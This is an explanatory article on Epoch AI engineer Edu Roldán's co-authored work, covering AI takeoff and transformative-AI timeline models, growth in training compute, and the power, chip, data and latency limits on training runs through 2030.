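# Edu Roldán's work at Epoch AI on the limits of AI scaling and the economics of automation

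## Roldán's role at Epoch AI and his work before August 2024

Edu Roldán is a software engineer at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI systems and uses it to forecast how the technology will develop. According to Epoch AI's staff page, he helps maintain the website and assists researchers with programming tasks. Epoch AI also credits him as an author on five publications.

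Roldán has been at Epoch AI from the start. Epoch dates its founding to 2021, and when it introduced itself to the public in 2022, it listed him as Eduardo Infante-Roldán in its founding team of seven. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thanks "Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán, and others at Epoch" in the acknowledgements of his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) for coding his economic model. Epoch credits the model's website to Sevilla and Edu Roldán.

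| Date | Work | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | An interactive model of AI takeoff speeds | Jaime Sevilla |
| May 2023 | Direct Approach interactive model | David Atkinson, Matthew Barnett, Ben Cottier, Tamay Besiroglu |
| May 2024 | Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year | Jaime Sevilla |
| August 2024 | Can AI scaling continue through 2030? | Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Ben Cottier, Josh You, Pablo Villalobos, Ege Erdil |
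| March 2025 | GATE: an integrated assessment model for AI automation | Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla, Matthew Barnett, Matej Vrzala, Robert Sandler |

The August 2024 report forecast that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Roldán led the engineering of GATE, an economic model. All five works are joint, so their forecasts are the teams' and not his alone. Roldán appears to have published no statement of his own on AI risk or policy, under any spelling of his name.

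### How researchers count compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and its training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run. Researchers write these large totals in short form, so 3e23 FLOP means 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

For a language model, a simple formula comes close to the true figure:

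compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the units of text it reads, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token, about two while the model predicts what comes next and about four while the training program calculates how to correct the parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15e23 FLOP, and Epoch's estimate is 3e23.

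A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best balance was about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. This is now known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they built to demonstrate it. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Under the rule, the same compute would have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The rule also implies that a developer with four times the compute should double both the model's size and the amount of data.

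A raw FLOP count leaves out improvements in algorithms. If a new training method needs 1e24 FLOP to reach a performance that used to take 1e25, a run of 1e24 FLOP with that method counts as 1e25. Researchers call this adjusted figure effective compute. Davidson's report, as Open Philanthropy published it, breaks the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors: software quality, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent.

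### The takeoff-speeds model

Davidson wanted to know how much time would pass between AI that can do a sizeable part of human work and AI that can do all of it. Epoch coded his model, ran the simulations and built a public website around it, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Visitors can enter parameter values in the site's "playground" and see graphs of the main variables change.

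The answer depends heavily on two quantities. One is the full-automation threshold, the effective training compute at which the modeller assumes AI can do every task in the economy. Davidson expressed it in "2022 FLOP", the number of FLOP a developer would need using 2022 algorithms. The other is the FLOP gap, the number of powers of ten between the effective compute at which AI first has large economic effects and that threshold. Davidson started the gap at AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and his best guess for its width was four powers of ten. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, crossing the gap would take four years.

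In the model, though, growth speeds up along the way. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical part of the website, sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and one input can partly replace another. At every time step, the output of the three functions determines how much can be invested and how good chips and algorithms have become. These determine the size of the next training run, and therefore the share of tasks AI can do. AI then contributes more to research in the following step.

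Epoch ran the simulation 10,000 times with different parameter values. The median date for AI able to do all cognitive work was 2045, and the median time to cross the gap was 3.6 years in the runs where such AI arrived before 2100. Nobody can measure the full-automation threshold in advance, and Epoch ran a second set of simulations that changed only the distribution for that threshold, making it more aggressive.

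### The Direct Approach model

The second tool, *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023), by Atkinson, Barnett, Roldán and colleagues, is much simpler. It forecasts a date for transformative AI by extrapolating existing trends, and it leaves out the economic feedback. They defined transformative AI as AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. Users could adjust spending on training, the price of hardware, progress in algorithms, and the compute that transformative AI requires.

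The fourth is the unusual one. It starts from the scaling law that Hoffmann's team fitted to their experiments:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because human text is never fully predictable. The gap between L and E measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. As training compute grows, the gap shrinks, so the judge has to read more text to be sure.

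The team then asked how long a text an AI would have to write without a human expert detecting it to count as transformative. They based this on scientific papers, which are about 5,600 tokens each, and set a default range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. People need more text to spot a machine than an ideal judge would, so the team used a "slowdown factor", with a median of 53, to convert between the two lengths. They then used the scaling law to calculate the compute required. Automating research may take less compute than imitating human text this closely, so they treated the result as a soft upper bound and shifted the distribution downward.

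The model estimates the supply of effective compute by multiplying spending, hardware performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. By default, it assumes that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million and that a dollar of hardware buys 4e17 FLOP, which gives about 2.4e25 FLOP. Spending then grows each year until it nears a ceiling between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. Hardware and algorithms improve at rates taken from past data, with a limit on how far algorithms can improve. In each simulation, transformative AI arrives in the first year when effective compute exceeds the requirement. The probability that it has arrived by a given year is the share of simulations in which it has done so.

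With the default values, the median date was 2029. The probability was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, and a tenth of the simulations gave a date of 2084 or later. The team warned readers not to take these numbers as its considered view. Several inputs came from polls of Epoch staff, including the slowdown factor, which the team called perhaps the most subjective of all. Epoch switched off the interactive controls when it rebuilt its website in March 2024, but left the code available.

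### How fast training compute grew up to 2024

Both tools need a figure for how quickly training runs are growing, which Sevilla and Roldán (2024) measured in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*. Their dataset held compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 98 in Epoch's 2022 study. A model counted as notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it was historically important, or many people used it in a product.

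They plotted the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the growth per year. To estimate the uncertainty, they used the bootstrap, refitting the line to a thousand random resamples of the data. They also checked whether a line with a bend or a jump, or a curve that keeps steepening, would fit better.

| Group | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
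|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models, recent | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Largest language models, recent | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Frontier models here are those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. The 9.5x figure for language models looks like an outlier, which Sevilla and Roldán attributed to catching up. Language models started small, reached the size of the largest AI systems around 2020, when GPT-3 was released, and grew more slowly afterward. Sevilla and Roldán had only a tentative explanation for the frontier's slowdown around 2018. Early researchers may have used far less hardware than they could have,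 which made growth easy until training runs passed about 1e22 FLOP and began to need large dedicated clusters.

The "4-5x a year" figure is a judgement based on a range of results. The recent frontier rate of 4.2x leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used an enormous amount of compute for their time. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3x. Epoch's older definition of a frontier model would have given 3.7x for the whole period. These differences compound quickly, so over two years compute would grow by a factor of 11 at 3.3x a year and 28 at 5.3x.

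As a check, Sevilla and Roldán projected forward from GPT-3. At 4x to 5x growth a year, the largest training run would reach 4e25 to 8e25 FLOP by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra is 5e25 FLOP, a good match, but the growth rates came partly from the same years being projected. Sevilla and Roldán acknowledged this and repeated the exercise using only data from before GPT-3. The growth rates then ranged from about 3x to 7x a year, which would put the largest run of December 2023 between roughly 1.4e25 and 3e26 FLOP. Gemini Ultra falls inside that range too, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for the projection.

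### Whether growth has held since

The largest training runs of August 2024 still used about 5e25 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year gives 8e26 FLOP by August 2026, and 5x a year gives about 1.25e27.

The trend held through the middle of 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran ahead of it. The largest training run Epoch AI names in an undated summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the 4x line stood at less than 2e26. But Epoch has named no larger run since, so its highest published figure is now below even the slower line's projection for the frontier. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), which it updated on November 5, still gives growth of 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models.

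That 5x figure is based mostly on older models. In December 2026, Hannah Ritchie of the data publication Our World in Data found that almost none of the past year's leading models have a compute estimate (Ritchie 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). Existing estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30. At 4x a year, that is about two and a half years of growth, which is longer than the time since August 2024.

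The companies have released one relevant fact, which suggests that training runs are smaller than the 4x line implies. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 1e26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A run of that size is at most an eighth of what the 4x line gives for August.

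Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov argued that they could well have used more than 1e26 FLOP. Nesov also guessed that a larger run, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, would take about 1.5e27 FLOP. That would be almost exactly on the 4x line for that month, but it is an outsider's guess about a model that does not exist yet. Better algorithms may account for part of the shortfall. Nesov thinks the improvements of 2026 made each FLOP worth about three times as much, so effective compute could have kept growing quickly while the raw FLOP count lagged.

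The hardware for a run on the trend line exists. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* how many such runs the biggest site could complete in a month. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took 2e25 FLOP, so twenty such runs would take 4e26 FLOP, and a run of 8e26 FLOP would have kept that data centre busy for about two months.

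## Power and chip supply as limits on training by 2030

In August 2024, seven researchers at Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and the team examined whether supply would allow that growth to continue until the end of the decade. Roldán is the fifth of the seven authors, but the report does not specify which parts are his.

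The team set its target by extending the trend in training compute from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with about 3.8e25 FLOP. Growth of 4.1x a year for six years multiplies that by about 4,750, which gives roughly 2e29 FLOP in 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which used about 10,000 times as much as the run for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

The team estimated what would be technically feasible, leaving aside whether companies would pay for it. It examined four possible limits: electric power, chips, training data, and communication delays within a training run. The first two depend mainly on how fast people can build things.

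### How the ranges were made

Each limit depends on several uncertain numbers, such as the growth of US data centre capacity or the length of a training run. For each number, the team estimated the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and fitted a smooth distribution to them. The simulation repeatedly draws a value for every input and calculates the largest run those values would permit. The middle 80% of the results form the 80% interval. Because the inputs mix published evidence with the team's own guesses, the interval reflects the team's judgement rather than a measured margin of error.

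The team correlated some of the inputs, because if all were drawn independently, high values of some would tend to cancel low values of others and make the range too narrow. Growth in data centre power and growth in chip production have a correlation of 0.5, since investors who fund one will probably fund the other. Run length and improvement in chip efficiency have a correlation of -0.7, since slow hardware progress makes a long run more worthwhile.

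Two of the published correlations seem to contradict the team's explanation for them. They link longer training runs to faster growth in power and in chip production, both at +0.5, but the team reasons that developers short of power or chips would train for longer, which implies negative correlations. If the simulation used the printed values, its power and chip intervals are somewhat wider than that reasoning supports.

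### The power a 2e29 run needs

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, the leading Nvidia chip of 2024. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network nearly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip. The cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW).

A run of 2e29 FLOP would be about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI did not expect it to need 5,000 times the power. Chips had been doing 1.28x more computation per watt each year, which comes to about 4x over six years. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would save another factor of two. Runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, and a run three times as long needs only a third of the power at any moment. Together these reduce the power requirement by a factor of 24:

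27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

The team rounded this to 6 gigawatts (GW). At the time, all US data centres together drew about 20 GW on average. A large aluminium smelter, one of the most power-intensive kinds of factory, draws around 1 GW.

Making the run three times longer lowers the power it needs without saving energy. Llama's run took 72 days, so the 2030 run would take about 216. A developer who wanted the model in 72 days would need about 17 GW.

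### Where the power could come from

The team thought a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, and the press had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a 5 GW campus called Stargate. With 5 GW, a developer could reach 2e29 FLOP only by training for more than 300 days. A 100-day run would reach about 7e28 FLOP.

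A company could get more by combining data centres in different places. The team estimated how much in four steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All US data centres | 40 GW, growing 15% a year | about 90 GW |
| Data centres not used for AI | 37 GW, growing 8% a year | about 60 GW |
| Left for AI | 90 GW - 60 GW | about 30 GW |
| Available to one training run | 26% of 30 GW | about 8 GW |

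The 26% share is the product of two estimates. Google probably owned the most AI chips at the start of 2024, with about a third of the total, and the team assumed that the leading company of 2030 would have a similar share of the power. It also assumed that this company could use 80% of its share for training. That figure follows if running last year's models takes as much compute as training them did and training compute grows fourfold every year, because new training then gets four units of compute for each unit spent on inference.

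The 80% interval for the final figure is 2 to 45 GW, enough for training runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. The interval is wide partly because the 30 GW for AI is the difference between two large numbers. If US capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, that difference would be about 12 GW, and at 20% it would be about 60 GW.

The team saw time as a bigger obstacle than money to building more power capacity. It estimated that new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of a cluster of H100s, and about 40% to the cost of a cluster of 2030 chips. New transmission lines, however, take about ten years, and new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. The team therefore assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

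### Training across distant sites

Combining data centres only helps if they can work on the same model. During training, the computers process a batch of data, calculate how each parameter should change, and update the model before starting the next batch. Several sites can split a batch, but they must all exchange their proposed changes before the update.

The distance between data centres turned out to matter little. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre connecting the main US data centre regions. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two trips, so there is time for about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, the rumoured maximum for GPT-4, the model could process 1.4e16 tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for a run of 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the target.

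Bandwidth, the amount of data the links can carry per second, is a tighter limit. One of the best network switches of 2024 would take about five seconds to send the changes for a 16-trillion-parameter model, which would cap the run at 3e28 FLOP. But operators can connect two sites through many switches at once, and switches improve by 40% to 60% a year. The team expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, enough for 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, a range entirely above the target.

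*Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2025 and written by Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, sets out a more detailed design. The design uses 4,800 km of fibre to connect 23 data centres near underused gas plants, with 10 GW of power in total. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and links of 6 petabits per second would let the data centres exchange their results in 0.22 seconds. Even if all other work stopped during the exchange, the training run would take less than 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

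With 2025 chips, those sites could perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, a quarter of the 2030 target. Sevilla and Troynikov describe only far smaller tests over such distances. In the largest, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find the power, because a network of sites needs more permits and has more points of failure.

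### The chips a 2e29 run needs

An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the computing speed of one H100, about 2e15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. In practice, chips in a training run achieve only part of their top speed, and Epoch AI assumed 40%. Six months is about 1.6e7 seconds, so:

16 million × 2e15 × 0.4 × 1.6e7 ≈ 2e29 FLOP

The number of physical chips would be much smaller, because the team expected new chips to be faster. They projected that chip speeds would grow 44% per year, making a 2030 chip about as fast as nine H100s.

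Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes them on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The shortages were in packaging and memory rather than wafers. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips.

Packaging is the step that joins the processor to its memory. New packaging capacity is slow to add because it needs complicated equipment from many suppliers. TSMC was expanding its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 a month at the end of 2024, and planned to grow it 60% a year through 2026. The processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is built in stacks so that it can supply data quickly. Its makers had sold almost all their output until 2026 and were expanding partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory. The team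 projected that production of AI processors would rise by 30% to 100% a year, based on the growth plans for packaging and memory.

The team used the figure of 100 million H100-equivalents in two ways. The first is as the world output needed for an on-trend run, which would use nearly 20 million, if one developer can obtain about 20% of production. The second is as the team's median forecast of what a single run could use in 2030, after companies have divided up the supply and set some aside for inference. A run on that many could reach 9e29 FLOP. If 100 million is 26% of the total, the world would have nearly 400 million, about four times the world output needed for the on-trend run.

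The 80% interval for a single run is 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. Chip supply would therefore keep a developer below the target only near the bottom of that range.

### Power since 2024

Epoch AI returned to the question of power in August 2025 with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimates that the power needed for the largest training runs would rise by 2.3x to 2.9x a year. This is the growth in training compute, 4.2x a year, divided by expected annual gains in efficiency of 33% to 52% and annual growth in run length of 10% to 20%. The largest runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW. By 2030, the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 GW, according to Epoch AI's summary, which also allows for the slightly slower historical trend of 2.2x a year.

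The 2024 estimate of 6 GW is toward the lower end of that range. In the new forecast, run length grows more slowly because many runs already last more than 100 days and developers want to adopt better methods quickly. It forecasts demand, though, and the researchers did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

Single sites have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads would bring that to roughly 1.2 GW, so the largest campus has already passed the bottom of the 1 to 5 GW range for 2030. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW for hardware in 2028, or about 2.7 GW in total. The list has no 5 GW campus, but it includes only projects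 that have started construction.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 is the leading site by computing speed. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. Six months of training there at 40% of top speed would use 1.4e28 FLOP, a fourteenth of the target. The record for a single site had been growing 3.3x a year, but Epoch AI expected it to stall until October 2027. It expected the record to then jump to 3.5 million in November, at QTS Cedar Rapids, and rise to 3.7 million at the start of 2028, at Meta's Hyperion. If the record grew 3.3x a year after that, one site would have 16 million H100-equivalents during 2029.

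It is harder to tell whether total US capacity is ahead of the forecast, because Epoch AI's estimates disagree. The 2024 report projected that 3 GW of AI data centres would grow 47% a year, which gives about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. The white paper with EPRI estimated US capacity at 5 GW in August 2025, close to that path. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page gives about 30 GW worldwide for the last quarter of 2025, and its *AI chips* page estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States. If the US had the same share of the power, its capacity would be about 22 GW, more than three times the forecast. Epoch AI derived the worldwide figure from chip sales, so it may include chips not yet installed, but a delay of a few months would not explain most of the gap.

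The assumption that one run can use 80% of a company's capacity now looks too high. Epoch AI found that AI companies were dividing their power about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the leading company could put only a third of its capacity into one run, the run's share of US AI power would fall from 26% to 11%. The white paper forecasts more than 50 GW of US AI capacity by 2030, and 11% of 50 GW is 5.5 GW, almost exactly what a 2e29 FLOP run needs. A company could still move capacity from inference to training for a few months, but it would serve fewer customers during that time.

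Researchers also disagree about how serious the power problem is. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. The magazine Works in Progress blames the grid connection process more than an energy shortage, noting that the median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months more recently. Four Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

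Construction so far supports the Epoch AI researchers' view, at least up to about 1 GW. Epoch AI (2025) reported that developers have built gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less, which is much shorter than the queue for a new power plant. Some of them started with their own gas generators and connected to the grid later. But in October 2025, Sevilla and Troynikov knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, so this method had not been shown to work for a 5 GW campus.

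### Chip supply since 2024

The chip forecast has held up well. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The forecast's 2024 inputs imply growth of 1.9x to 2.9x a year, assuming that processor production grows 30% to 100% a year and processors get 44% faster each year. Growth may have slowed further in the newest data, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

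By Epoch AI's count, manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5x a year, it would reach nearly 800 million by the end of 2029, twice what the 2024 median implies. A 2e29 FLOP training run would need 16 million, or 2% of the 2029 total. Sustaining that growth for four years would require much more packaging and memory capacity, but the run would remain possible even if growth fell well short of 2.5x a year.

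A developer still has to obtain the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so none of them is likely to have had 26% alone. That group excludes Google, the basis for the 2024 estimate. The same page includes a May 2026 finding that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply capacity, which gives companies a reason to use their chips to serve paying customers instead of for a larger training run.

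### Construction times

Another Epoch AI analysis is more pessimistic about the pace. It argues that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Each step also takes longer to build than the one before:

| Compute investment | What it requires | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
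| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On this estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to building times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer building times would delay it until about 2035. The argument applies to all the compute a company owns, so its training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if it moved compute from other uses.

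There is little sign of the slowdown yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, both faster than the 2.2x in the analysis. The longest delay in the table, the four to five years needed to build an advanced chip factory, may also not apply to a 2e29 run. A new factory would need to be under way by now to supply chips in 2030, but the run may not require one. The 2024 team assumed that only about 20% of TSMC's most advanced wafers would go to AI chips. If TSMC used all of them for AI, and packaging and memory kept up, the team estimated that a single run could reach 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP without any factories beyond those already in its forecast.

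## Data and latency as limits, and the report's combined forecast

Power and chips determine how many FLOP a developer can perform. The 2024 report's other two limits are data and latency. A training run needs enough data, and the steps that must happen one after another have to finish in time.

### How much text there is

In 2024, the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines list, contains about 500 trillion once duplicates are gone. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 25 trillion parameters:

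6 × 25e12 × 500e12 = 7.5e28 FLOP

If training compute grows 4x a year, runs would reach that size in about five years. Under this rule, compute rises with the square of the data, so a run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, well over the 500 trillion available in 2024. The team expected the stock to grow 50% by 2030, which would be nearly enough for that run.

The stock could be as small as 100 trillion tokens if developers used only existing collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, or as large as 3,000 trillion with private data. The central estimate also assumes that filtering for quality cuts the usable text to about a fifth, and that training on the remainder five times makes up for the loss.

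### Images and video

The internet also holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The team's central guess was that each image or second of video counts as 22 tokens, which adds 440 trillion tokens, almost as many as the text provides. Text, images and video together would allow a training run of about 2.7e29 FLOP, slightly above the target.

The team wrote that images and video would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone would. That would be right if images and video tripled the stock of data, as the report's introduction suggests. Under the report's central estimates, however, the stock grows by slightly less than a factor of two, which raises the limit by a factor of 3.5.

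The exchange rate between images and text tokens is very uncertain, and the team's estimates range from 2 to 290 tokens per image. The low figure comes from research suggesting that a tiny image, 32 pixels square, adds only two or three words' worth of information to a caption. The high figure comes from software that encodes each image as 256 symbols from a large vocabulary. Images and video add 8% to the text data at the low figure and nearly twelve times the amount of text at the high one. Across this range, the largest possible training run grows from about 9e28 to 1.2e31 FLOP.

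The team then accounted for its uncertainty about the size of the data stocks, the share that survives filtering, and how many times a model can usefully train on the same data. The resulting 80% interval is 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The upper bound is more than 3,000 times the lower bound, compared with 100 times for power and 50 times for chips. Even this wide interval leaves open whether training on video improves a model's reasoning, a question on which the team found little research.

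A developer who ran out of data could still train a larger model on the same tokens, with smaller gains. According to the team, the Chinchilla formula implies that developers could go up to 3,000 times past the recommended balance of model size and data before the gain from extra compute fell to a tenth. But many models are now sparse, meaning each token passes through only part of the network, and these might use up the data with a tenth of the compute or less. The team left both possibilities out of its forecast.

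### The cost of synthetic data

AI models can also write training data. Epoch AI estimated the compute an existing model would need to write all the data for a new one with ten times its training compute. If the existing model has N parameters, the new one should have √10 times as many under the Chinchilla rule, or about 3.2N.

Training the new model takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or about 19N FLOP. The old model needs only 2N FLOP to write a token, but its ordinary output would not be good enough to teach a better model. Earlier Epoch AI research had found that reasoning step by step improves a model's output about as much as ten times more training compute would, but takes ten times as much compute to produce the output. Writing a good enough token therefore takes 20N FLOP, about the same as training on it, so the total compute doubles. Of a total of 2e29 FLOP, 1e29 would be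 left for training.

There was a precedent for using this much compute to generate data. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and most writing has no such test. If developers can't check synthetic text reliably, its quality may stop improving however much compute they use. Models trained on too much AI output can also get worse, a problem known as model collapse. In 2024, the team had not seen anyone use the method successfully at scale in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The team expected synthetic data to help, but left it out of the forecast.

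### The latency wall

Adding chips does not remove the latency wall, because batches must follow one another and each batch must pass through the layers in order. Each layer takes a minimum amount of time, however little work each chip has to do.

The team's calculation starts with matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in a model. These are the numbers for a model of 700 trillion parameters, with delays in microseconds (µs):

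| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix multiplication | 4.5 µs on the chip + 9.2 µs to combine results between chips | 13.7 µs |
| One layer | 8 × 13.7 µs | 110 µs, rounded up to 120 µs |
| One batch | 120 µs × about 900 layers | 0.11 seconds |
| Number of batches | 1.4e16 tokens / 60 million per batch | about 230 million |
| The whole run | 0.11 seconds × 230 million | about nine months |

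Data pass through each layer twice, once for prediction and once for correction, with four multiplications each time, for a total of eight. The number of layers is assumed to grow roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters. The longest training run the team considered was nine months, and the largest model that fits within that time has 700 trillion parameters. Training it takes 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the target.

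This assumes that the chips working together on each multiplication are all in the same server, which usually holds eight. Very large runs would have to spread each multiplication over more servers, and each doubling of the number of servers adds about 10 µs to it. In the team's example, a cluster of 300 million H100s has 16 servers combining their results after every multiplication. Each multiplication then takes 50 µs and each layer 400 µs, which lowers the cap to 7e30 FLOP.

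Larger batches would help because the model would need fewer of them. Each batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and once that estimate is precise, adding more data achieves little. A better model has smaller errors left, which take more data to detect, so the useful batch size probably grows as models improve. Assuming it grows with the cube root of model size, the team estimated a cap of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. The team wrote that growing batches would raise the cap tenfold, but its range for fixed batches, 2e30 to 2e32 FLOP, is hardly different.

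### Efficiency falls before the wall

The 4.5 µs figure comes from experiments by Ege Erdil, one of the report's seven authors, and David Schneider-Joseph. Their 2024 paper, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, puts the absolute limit at about 2e31 FLOP. In it, they thank Roldán and Andrew Lucas for work on the interactive version of the model.

In their formula, the limit rises with the square of this quantity:

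(batch size / number of layers) × (length of run / delay per multiplication)

The result is close to the 6e31 in Epoch AI's report, but the inputs are very different. The report's example has batches 15 times larger and a run three times longer, which raise the limit. It also has nine times as many layers and more than three times the delay per layer, which lower it. These differences nearly cancel, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears.

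Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also found that efficiency starts to drop noticeably at a much smaller scale. For a three-month run on H100s with standard networking, this happens at about 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 target. When more chips share a model, each does a smaller piece of the work and spends more of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips.

Epoch AI acknowledged in a footnote that waiting for memory would probably become a problem before latency did, but left this delay out of the forecast. A 2e29 FLOP run on such a network would therefore need more chips and power than the report calculated. Better networking could avoid most of this increase. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that specialised connections already on sale in 2024 would keep efficiency high for runs of up to about 1e30 FLOP.

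### The combined forecast

A training run has to fit within all four limits:

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

The team concluded that training runs of up to 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first limit reached and chips the second. Latency is the only limit whose whole range lies above 2e29 FLOP. The low end of the data range is below that of the chip range, so data could run short before chips do. The team thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has added 100 GW before.

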